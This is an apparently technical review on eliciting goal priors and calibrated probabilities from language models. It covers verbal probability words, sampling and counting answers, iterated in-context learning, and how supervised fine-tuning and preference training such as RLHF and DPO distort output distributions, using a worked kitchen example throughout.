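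Answers also vary between calls. When Jhang repeated single-estimate prompts, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Averaging several answers reduces this variation.

The order in which a prompt lists the goals can affect the model's response. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal on the list, and that all four models in the study neglected goals in the middle. The researchers inferred this from the models' explanations and didn't systematically reorder the goals. Rotating the list, as with lettered options, is a simple precaution.

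### What "unlikely" means

Words avoid false precision, but someone has to turn them into numbers before applying Bayes' rule. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how 19 models do this. They asked each model what probability each of 11 expressions describes, from "impossible" to "certain", and repeated every question ten times. They compared the answers with a synthesis of 20 studies of people.

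The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost exactly the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. People disagree about this word, and some take it to mean close to zero and others close to 50.

Models generally gave higher probabilities than people did to both positive words, such as "likely", and negative ones, such as "unlikely". The gap was about 2 points larger for the negative words. Petridis and colleagues call this difference only suggestive because it was borderline statistically significant and disappeared when they also asked for an explanation.

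These differences can change a prior even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model describes coffee as "likely" and both tea and the cat as "possible", and we take "likely" to mean 70. Dividing by the total gives coffee a probability of 0.41 if "possible" means 51, and 0.49 if it means 37.

One solution is to build the conversion table from the model's own numbers, provided the model uses the words consistently. To test this consistency, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B, the difference was over 26 points, which is worse than the average error of about 25 from always answering 50.

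Even an error of 4.5 percentage points is larger than the probability of a goal that one person in fifty has, which is 2%. Stated probabilities also take only a few distinct values, with GPT-5.4 giving nine different numbers in 150 trials.

The questions that convert words into numbers should leave out Maya's goals. Earlier work that Petridis and colleagues cite found that models assign a higher number to the same expression when they consider the accompanying statement true. If the question were about "likely to want coffee", the model's estimate of whether Maya wants coffee could affect the probability twice, once in the choice of word and again in its conversion.

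### Five estimates instead of one

Jhang's own experiment tests a format meant to reduce extreme answers, in which the model gives five estimates of a single probability and a weight for each. For Maya, the prompt might read: "Give five estimates of the probability that she wants to make tea first. Weight each by how likely you think it is to be right, with weights that sum to 1." If the estimates are 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average is 20.5%. The weights sum to 1 only across the estimates for tea, so the averages for different goals can still total more or less than 100%.

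The questions come from a collection of photo captions, each paired with a statement that might be true. Added sentences make the statement more or less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Each model estimated the statement's probability with and without the added sentence, in separate calls.

The main tests covered 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and means of access. Two small models that Jhang ran locally answered questions about 240 caption–statement pairs, and the rest about 120. Jhang counted answers of at most 5% or at least 95% as extreme. Movement is the average number of points by which the estimate shifted in the expected direction after a new sentence. Six of the configurations gave these results:

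| Model | Extreme answers: one estimate | Extreme answers: five | Movement: one estimate | Movement: five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, run locally | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |

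Asking for five estimates reduced the proportion of extreme answers in all 15 configurations, by between 0.065 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 0.391 (Qwen3.5 4B). But the estimates also moved less in 14 of the 15, by 2.3 to 13.7 points. They moved slightly more for Claude Sonnet 5.5, though that increase could easily be chance.

Jhang had no human probabilities for these questions, so the results can't show whether the smaller movements were more accurate. A goal prior has to respond to the scene, though it doesn't need to respond to a person's actions. A format that makes a model respond less to a new sentence about a photo might also make it respond less to the fact that Maya has a cat.

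Getting fewer extreme answers may not be an improvement either. On a list of ten goals, most of the true probabilities could be below 5%. Averaging several estimates can make these probabilities too high, since an estimate can be far above a small probability but not far below it. For example, the unweighted average of 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20% is 5.8%, although three of the five estimates are 2% or lower.

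Taking the estimate with the highest weight partly avoids this. In 14 of the 15 configurations, that estimate moved more than the weighted average, which moved more than the unweighted average. Jhang thought of this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory.

The experiment also tried introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as fact. This reduced the movement in the estimates by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. A developer who knows that Maya has a cat should therefore write "Maya has a cat" in the prompt rather than "A neighbour says Maya has a cat".

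In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, Jhang compared the usual five-estimate format with one that allowed only a JSON object. On a measure that adds the movements for stated and reported facts, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 26.5 to 13.4 points with the JSON-only format, even though the weights summed to about 1 in 99% of its answers. GPT-4.1 mini's score hardly changed. The test used only 30 pairs and two old models, but the drop is a reason to compare a bare JSON prompt with one that lets the model write some text first.

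### Scores that already include the actions

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* uses the whole-distribution format, but its prompt includes some of the agent's actions, in order, along with a description of the planning problem and a list of possible goals. The model must score every goal from 0 to 1, with the scores summing to 1, then name the highest-scoring goal, or all of them if there is a tie.

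The problems involve stacking lettered blocks, controlling a simple campus setting, delivering packages and operating dock robots, and they have about 14 candidate goals on average. The researchers compared the models with a method that uses landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a goal must include. The method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that appear in the actions seen so far. An answer counts as correct if the true goal ranks first or ties for first.

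| Share of actions shown | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Landmark method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 47% | 67% | 45% |
| 30% | 32% | 37% | 69% | 59% |
| 50% | 36% | 45% | 77% | 69% |
| 70% | 38% | 55% | 86% | 87% |
| 100% | 45% | 79% | 97% | 99% |

GPT-4o was no more accurate when given all the actions than when given a tenth of them, and it did worse in between. GPT-5.4 improved substantially, but only GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model, came close to the landmark method. GPT-OSS led when given 10% of the actions, partly because it named more goals, an average of 4.9 compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. If credit for a correct answer is split among all the goals named, GPT-OSS scores 28% and the landmark method 39%. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5 9B, often returned nothing and never exceeded 25%.

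These scores are posteriors, because the model has seen the actions. GPT-4o may have started with a prior so strong that the actions barely mattered, or it may have misjudged how well the actions fitted each goal. A single set of scores isn't enough to tell which error occurred. Eliciting only the prior and applying Bayes' rule outside the model, as CoCo-TAMP does, makes it possible to check each part separately. GPT-4o's flat results are another reason to do the update outside the model.

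Some models, such as GPT-OSS, can do much of the updating themselves, but choosing the right goal is easier than assigning it the right probability. In one example, GPT-OSS counted how many facts in each goal were already true and divided each count by the total, which gave the leading goal 3/35, or about 0.09. These scores sum to one, but the number of matching facts doesn't measure how probable a goal is. The benchmark also provides little information about priors, because nobody has recorded how often people want one stack of lettered blocks instead of another.

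### Does reasoning first help?

The prompt in the goal-recognition study asked for the scores before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't influence them. However, GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. This suggests that extended reasoning helped GPT-OSS use the actions, though the models also differ in other ways.

Estimating a prior differs because there are no actions to work through. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models became better calibrated as they reasoned, and that their advantage over non-reasoning models was greater at larger sizes. Forcing them to reason for longer didn't reliably improve calibration further. They also rarely stated a confidence below 55%, though most of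 the probabilities in a prior over goals should be lower than that.

Forecasting results also give some support for reasoning. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Forecasts from a simple search-and-think method were much worse at low reasoning effort, while those from a method that split each question into structured steps stayed fairly stable. A prompt that tells the model which steps to take may therefore provide some of the benefit of a high-effort setting.

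In other tests, reasoning made overconfidence worse. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the confidence levels that experts had attached to statements. On climate statements, its overconfidence rose from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as its reasoning allowance grew from 0 to 384 tokens. On a second dataset, it rose from 15.6 to 35.6 points with 320 tokens. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also argues that reasoning inflates stated confidence, and recommends comparing it with token probabilities where available.

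Part of the disagreement may come from what the numbers measure. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning that it can solve the question from its confidence afterwards that its answer is right. Neither number represents a share of people. Reasoning length is also a poor guide, because harder questions may produce both longer reasoning and more doubt. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, but had no simple relationship with calibration.

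Asking a model to explain its number, even briefly, can introduce new errors. When Petridis and colleagues did this, most models became more consistent with themselves but differed more from one another. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes misread the task and estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur, which led it to give "almost certain" a probability of 1%.

Studies that ask models to estimate shares of people come closer to eliciting a prior over goals. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had models predict what proportion of people would apply a label, such as hate speech, to a post. Telling ordinary post-trained models to reason step by step brought their predictions closer to the human proportions in 72% of comparisons on a random sample.

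Ni and colleagues also tested models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose training rewards reasoning that reaches a verifiably correct answer. They compared each with an ordinary post-trained model built on the same base model. The R1 models were closer to the human proportions in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on the items where people were most evenly divided. Ni and colleagues point out that R1's training favours tasks with one correct answer, which may explain the poor results on divided items. A similar problem could affect a prior over what someone in a kitchen wants when 55 people in 100 want coffee and 45 want tea.

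More recent models also show no consistent gain from extra reasoning. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and varied the reasoning effort of nine of the models. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium, but only to 37% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's error stayed at about 23% throughout. Across all the reasoning models, more effort improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

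The same models were badly overconfident about their estimates. Hobor and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. On questions from an American health survey, the median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Models did much better on rare conditions than on common ones, which suggests that they tend to give low percentages when unsure. A goal prior could likewise put too little probability on a common goal that people seldom write about.

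## Counting sampled answers

Counting how often each goal comes up in repeated answers doesn't require log-probabilities or numbers written by the model, so it works with any model that can answer a question. However, it assumes that the model's answers vary between calls in the same way that goals vary between people. Related assumptions have done poorly in most of the recent tests.

### The procedure

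The prompt describes Maya's situation as before and asks for one goal: "What is the first thing she wants to do? Name one goal in a few words." The system sends this prompt, say, 100 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The collapsing map assigns each answer to a goal. If 62 answers are about coffee, 30 about tea and 8 about the cat, the estimated probabilities are 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08.

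Counting sampled answers doesn't require a list of every wording of each goal. The probability that an answer names coffee is the total probability of all the strings that the map assigns to coffee, and the share of coffee answers estimates that total directly. Counting also doesn't penalize long descriptions. With a reasoning model, it averages over different lines of reasoning, whereas the letter probabilities from a single run reflect only one.

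The count can still be wrong if the map assigns answers to the wrong goal. Suppose 12 of the 30 tea answers are "put the kettle on", but half the people this describes go on to make coffee. Coffee should then have 68 answers and tea 24. More calls won't fix this, because the same proportion of answers will be assigned to the wrong goal.

### How many calls

If the model names a goal with probability p, the share of n independent answers that name it has a standard error of

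√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.2, that is 0.04 with 100 calls and 0.02 with 400. Halving the error always takes four times as many calls.

Rare goals need the most calls. A goal with a probability of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.014 after 100 calls, which is 70% of the probability itself. A goal with a probability of 0.01 doesn't appear in 37% of 100-call runs, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. It takes about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

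A count of zero would rule a goal out for good. The usual remedy is to add a small pseudo-count to every goal before dividing:

p(g) = (count of g + a) / (n + a × number of goals)

With a = 0.5, Maya's counts become:

| Goal | Answers | With 0.5 added | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 62 | 62.5 | 0.61 |
| Make tea | 30 | 30.5 | 0.30 |
| Feed the cat | 8 | 8.5 | 0.08 |
| Something else | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

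The pseudo-count should be smaller when the list is long. If the list had 40 goals that never came up, adding 0.5 to each would give them a combined probability of about a sixth. Dividing a single pseudo-answer equally among all the goals avoids this.

Pseudo-counts protect against bad luck in a small sample. They do little for a common goal that the model hardly ever names.

### Decoding settings and repeated prompts

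The effect of temperature on the counts depends on how the answers are worded. Suppose the model begins its answer with "coffee", "espresso" or "latte", each with probability 0.2, or with "tea", with probability 0.4. At temperature 1, 60% of the answers are about coffee. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities before normalising them, which lowers coffee's share to 43% and makes tea the more common answer. Lowering the temperature therefore brings back surface-form competition, which counting was supposed to avoid. At temperature 2, coffee's share rises to 68%.

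Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold. If the first token settles the goal and the probabilities are 0.62 for coffee, 0.30 for tea and 0.08 for the cat, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only coffee and tea. Their shares become 0.67 and 0.33, and the cat never appears, however many calls the system makes. Top-k has a similar effect because it keeps only a fixed number of tokens. It is best to turn both off when counting answers.

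Some commercial models restrict which sampling settings developers can change. According to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message developers get when they set a temperature for those models. Anthropic's *Release Notes* state that the older Claude Opus 4.1 accepts either temperature or top-p, but not both. When developers can't choose the settings, the counts describe the model under its vendor's settings, which may exclude rare answers.

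Repeating an identical prompt gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but it doesn't remove any bias due to the wording. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked a model to pick at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", and it favoured "up". When they reordered the list to "up, down, left, right, fire", it favoured "left" and "right".

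It is therefore better to divide 400 calls among eight phrasings of the question than to send one phrasing 400 times. With 50 calls per phrasing and a true share of 0.2, the standard error for each phrasing is 0.057. If tea's share ranges from 0.10 to 0.35 across phrasings, chance alone is unlikely to explain the spread, and the standard error of 0.02 for the combined count is too small. Developers also need to check that their software isn't caching the first response and returning it for every identical request.

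### Several answers from one call

Asking for 100 answers in a single call is cheaper, and a system for tracking people's intentions takes this approach. Huang, Pohovey and colleagues (2024), in *LIT*, describe a robot sous-chef that works out which step of a recipe a cook is on and hands over what the next step requires. The robot needs conditional probabilities, such as how likely a cook who has been slicing tomatoes is to slice cucumbers next. They propose three ways of getting these from a language model:

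- Ask for the probability. They treat this as a baseline, because the number may be unreliable if the training text has little about the subject.
- Ask what the model expects, and measure how similar the generated text is to each candidate.
- Ask for a large number of different examples in one call, match each to the most similar candidate, and count.

The robot starts with equal probabilities for the steps that could come first. After that, its prior at each moment comes from the probabilities of moving from one step to another, which are estimated by counting examples. It uses text similarity to estimate the likelihood of what the camera records.

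Neither similarity nor a list of different examples is a good source for a goal prior. "Slice tomatoes" resembles "slice cucumbers" even if the cook has just finished slicing the tomatoes. A model that lists ten different things Maya might want could mention coffee and watering the plants once each, although far more people want coffee. Huang and colleagues compared measures of similarity by running the tracker on one recording of a salad being made, with a fixed table of probabilities for moving between steps, so their experiment doesn't show how well counting works.

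Answers aren't independent when the model sees each one before it writes the next, even if the prompt leaves out the word "different". When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a long list of random digits, the list sometimes repeated itself every ten digits. The first number in a list also didn't follow the requested distribution. In another test, they made a separate call for each digit but showed the model all its previous answers, and it tended to avoid repeating the most recent ones.

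In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) compared the two approaches by asking 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions, such as the uniform and the normal, both in one response and in 1,000 separate calls. With single responses, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions and the best model on 40%. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none. Single responses probably did better because a model can compensate for its earlier numbers, but this also means the numbers aren't independent.

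A list of ten answers is therefore more like one rough statement of the whole distribution than like ten draws from it. The standard error formula doesn't apply within a list, though comparing the totals from several separate lists gives some idea of how much they vary.

### When every call gives the most likely answer

Separate calls can fail to reproduce a probability even when the prompt states it. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and made 100 calls for each value of p. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always answered "0" when p was below 0.5 and "1" when it was above. At p = 0.45, it answered "1" only 2% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum, made no real difference, and the other seven models behaved in much the same way.

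Asking for more answers per call brought the average closer to the correct value, but the answers were not independent draws. With two answers per call, the first still followed the step from "0" to "1" at p = 0.5. The second tended to compensate, so at p = 0.49 the model usually answered "0" first and "1" second. Yang and Zhang scored the distance from the correct average on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is a full step. Gemini scored 0.50 with two answers per call, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten.

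Even in lists of ten answers, the frequencies at the ninth and tenth positions were each far from the requested probabilities, so keeping only the last answer wouldn't help. The number of 1s per list also varied too little. At p = 0.15, a fair process gives exactly one "1" in about 35% of lists of ten and three or more in 18%. Most models gave exactly one far more often than that, while Qwen 3 almost always gave none. Picking one answer at random from each list would give roughly the right shares for most of the models, but it would require generating ten answers to use one.

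If Maya's goals followed the same pattern, a model that considered coffee twice as likely as tea would name coffee in nearly all of 100 calls. The evidence for this is indirect, because the prompts stated the probabilities and a question about Maya doesn't. In one of Yang and Zhang's tests, though, five models had to work out the probabilities themselves. They had to assign an ambiguous piece of genetic data to gene A or gene B, after 1,000 clear cases of A and 1,500 of B. The models correctly reasoned that they should choose A 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

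Tests with descriptions of people are closer to Maya's case. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 image prompts, each describing a person in a coat, and specified what share of the people should have each attribute. Hispanic people were supposed to make up 20%, but they made up 0% of the people GPT-4o described. Adding a pseudo-count of 0.5 would raise that share to only about 0.05%. The seven coat colours were supposed to be equally common, but 96% of Llama 3.3's coats were green.

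Models can also favour one option even when all the options are equally good. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times per question at temperature 1. Their randomness index is 1 for an even spread and 0 when every answer is the same. On English text questions, it was 0.78 for Kimi K2.5, 0.60 for GPT 5.1 and 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a choice between two options, 0.11 corresponds to a split of about 98.5 to 1.5. Kimi's index fell to 0.18 in Chinese, so a high index in one language may not carry over to another.

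Changing the decoding settings doesn't seem to solve the problem. Gu and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time, and the models failed under every setting. Temperatures as high as 10 mostly added unreadable answers. Base models' token probabilities were much closer to uniform than those of post-trained models, so the choice of model may matter more than the settings.

Putting an outside random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt did work. Sufficiently large models could convert it into a draw from a stated distribution, such as left 0.2, right 0.4, up 0.3 and down 0.1. To do this for Maya, the model would first have to assign a probability to each goal, and it is simpler to ask for those probabilities than to reconstruct them from hundreds of draws.

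If 98 out of 100 answers are coffee, the count alone can't show whether the model's estimate is that nearly everyone wants coffee or whether it outputs the most common goal each time. A quick check is to ask the model how many of 100 such people would want coffee. An answer of 60 would suggest that it is just outputting the most common goal.

### Iterated in-context learning

Another way to use sampled answers is to let each answer determine the next prompt. This method, known as iterated learning, began as a model of how languages evolve, and psychologists later used it to study people's priors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied it to GPT-4. To find the model's prior over how long men live, they:

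1. Started with a man's current age.
2. Asked GPT-4 to predict the age he would reach.
3. Drew a new current age at random between 1 and the predicted age.
4. Put the new age into the next prompt and repeated steps 2 and 3.

In general, the model infers a hypothesis h from data d, the program draws new data from the likelihood P(d | h), and the two steps repeat. If the model samples h from its posterior, P(h | d), and the program's likelihood matches the model's, this is a Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing from a joint distribution. After enough rounds, the hypotheses follow the prior P(h), whatever the starting point.

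Maya's kettle example shows why. With the original prior of 0.5 for coffee, 0.2 each for tea and the cat, and 0.1 for something else, she fills the kettle on half of mornings. The posterior probability of coffee is 0.60 when she fills it and 0.40 when she doesn't. A model that samples from these posteriors therefore names coffee half the time on average, which matches the prior, and it names the other goals at their prior rates too.

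For each question, Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1 and kept each chain's final answer, so 100 draws took 1,200 calls. The chains settled after 1 to 11 rounds. For quantities such as lifespans and cake baking times, the most common values matched those from earlier studies of people. For the reigns of pharaohs, GPT-4 gave more accurate values than people, who tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned.

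They also tested whether a prior from the chains could predict GPT-4's other judgements about how strongly one thing causes another. When the cause produced the effect, the correlation was 0.86 with this prior and 0.85 with a uniform prior. When the cause prevented the effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. This is modest evidence for the prior from the chains, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

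The method fails if the model gives its best guess instead of sampling from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how this can produce a false prior. In Zhu and Griffiths's coin experiment, GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. The chains ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, which resembled the human results. But a model that only multiplied the observed count by ten, predicting 30 heads after 3 in 10, would produce the same pattern without any prior. Each prediction sets the probability of heads for the next ten flips, so the number of heads drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays.

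For such a model, the share of chains that end at 100% heads equals the share of heads at the start. Cui and Yu therefore start the chains from different values and check whether the final distribution changes. GPT-4o mini failed this test on coin flips, and its results closely matched the predicted shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every starting value, and the two Claude models' distributions centred on 50% heads rather than the extremes. All the models passed on life expectancy.

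Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the result is a prior. GPT-4o's coin chains nearly always ended at 100% heads, wherever they started, because it avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu attribute this mainly to the procedure, not to a belief that coins always land heads. The same could happen with Maya. When she doesn't fill the kettle, coffee is still more probable than the cat, at 0.40 to 0.38, so a model that always names the most probable goal would name coffee either way. Every chain would then end at coffee, giving it an estimated prior of 1 when the true prior is 0.5. Sending the same prompt several times at one step of the chain would reveal the problem, since the answers would never vary.

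A chain's settling is also weak evidence, because a chain can settle on a single distribution even when the model's conditional probabilities contradict one another (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026, *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*). The result is then a compromise between them. In Choi and colleagues' method, the model writes 16 values, then repeatedly redraws one at a time while seeing the other 15 in random order. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this reproduced uniform and normal distributions better than separate calls did, and the values depended less on one another than values written in a single list. With the instruction-tuned version, some of the bias remained. For a goal prior, the 16 values could be the goals of 16 people in Maya's situation, but the paper did not test the method on goals.

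## How preference fine-tuning changes each kind of number

Preference fine-tuning rewards a model for answers that raters like, and the answer they like best may be true of only half the people in question. A model that always answers "coffee" could earn higher ratings than one that sometimes answers "tea", although the varied answers would make a better goal prior.

### How a reward reshapes a distribution

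In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y) that predicts raters' preferences. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution p is from the reference distribution p_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

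p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

This is because the objective equals a constant minus β × KL(p ‖ q), where q is the normalised right-hand side. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when p equals q. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but it has the same optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives coffee 0.5, tea 0.3 and the cat 0.2, and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With β = 0.2, the optimum is:

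| Answer | Reference | Reward | exp(reward / 0.2) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.5 | 1 | 148.4 | 74.2 | 0.95 |
| Make tea | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 3.7 | 0.05 |
| Feed the cat | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.003 |

The odds of coffee against the cat rise from 2.5 to about 370. If these numbers became Maya's prior, reaching the same posterior for the cat would require evidence 148 times as strong. A stronger penalty limits the change. With β = 1, the probabilities would be 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

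This can happen even when raters judge people correctly. Developers commonly fit rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z)). Suppose raters choose between each pair of answers in proportion to their shares, so that they choose coffee (0.5) over tea (0.3) five times out of eight. The fitted rewards are then the logarithms of the shares, so the optimum multiplies each reference probability by the matching share raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model already has the right shares and β = 0.2, the optimum is proportional to the sixth powers of the shares, and coffee again ends up with 0.95.

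This is the theoretical optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it. The formula predicts no change when every answer has the same reward, because the exponentials cancel. It therefore can't by itself explain collapse on questions with many equally good answers.

### When raters favour familiar text

One explanation is typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model it by adding a term to the reward:

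r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and the reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. Their version also has a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

If α is positive, the exponent on the reference distribution is greater than one. When several answers are equally good, the last factor cancels and only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. The exponent has the same effect on whole answers as lowering the temperature. With an exponent of 3, a reference distribution of 0.5 for coffee, 0.2 for tea, 0.2 for the cat and 0.1 for anything else becomes 0.88, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.007.

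Because the exponent applies to complete answers and not to goals, it also brings back surface-form competition, just as a low temperature does.

To check whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and tested whether a base model assigned a higher probability to the answer rated more helpful. The fitted α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

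This is good evidence that raters tend to favour more probable text, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict.

The fitted α also needs rescaling before it goes into the formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. With β = 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7. But if both answers are 100 tokens long, their totals differ by 100 times as much as their averages, so the matching α is 0.0057 and the exponent is only 1.06. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish that the effect is large.

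Measurements from the same paper suggest that preference data are only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues had copies of the Tulu 3 models from different stages of training write poems, and scored diversity from 0 to 100% by how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, diversity was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and 10.8% after DPO. The larger drop came before the model had seen any preference comparisons, so raters' typicality bias in those comparisons can't explain it.

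### Why a base model's answers can be calibrated

If preference rewards distort probabilities, a model trained without them might be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain when this should hold for sampled answers grouped by meaning. After showing the model five worked examples, they sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. They took the largest group as the model's prediction and its share of the answers as the model's confidence.

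Nakkiran and colleagues start from the loss that base models minimise in training, the log score summed over tokens. Suppose that when a model gives its top group a probability of 0.7, that group is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 and raising the other groups in proportion would improve the model's average log score by about 0.02 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss, and argue that a well-trained base model should have few such easy improvements left.

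The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its own answers. To make "Paris" less likely as its answer about the capital of France, it has to change the probability of the first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". It therefore has to estimate what its answer is likely to be before writing anything. There are partial proofs for this part of the argument, but the support is mainly experimental.

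The experiments consisted of more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

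Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, but DPO does not.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before answering, also harmed calibration on the mathematics problems. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident because different lines of reasoning led to different answers, so the most common answer made up only a modest share of the 50 answers even though it was almost always right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the school-level problems and overconfident on the harder set.

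To test the explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons for base models of five sizes to predict the distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

These results suggest eliciting a goal prior by asking a base model for a short answer without reasoning. But they all come from questions with a fixed correct answer, and they cover only confidence in the top group. The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training text, and a prior that matched that text would still have its reporting bias.

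### The change at each training stage

A different test measures whether a model can draw from a distribution when the prompt states it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models for one draw per call and compared 200 draws with the target. They used five targets, including a fair coin, a 70–30 choice and uneven choices among five options. OLMo-2 7B, an open model with a released copy from each stage, gave these average TV distances:

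| Training so far | TV distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| With DPO added | 0.411 |
| With reinforcement learning on checkable answers added | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about two-fifths of the rise. The stages build on one another, so the table doesn't show how DPO alone would have changed the base model.

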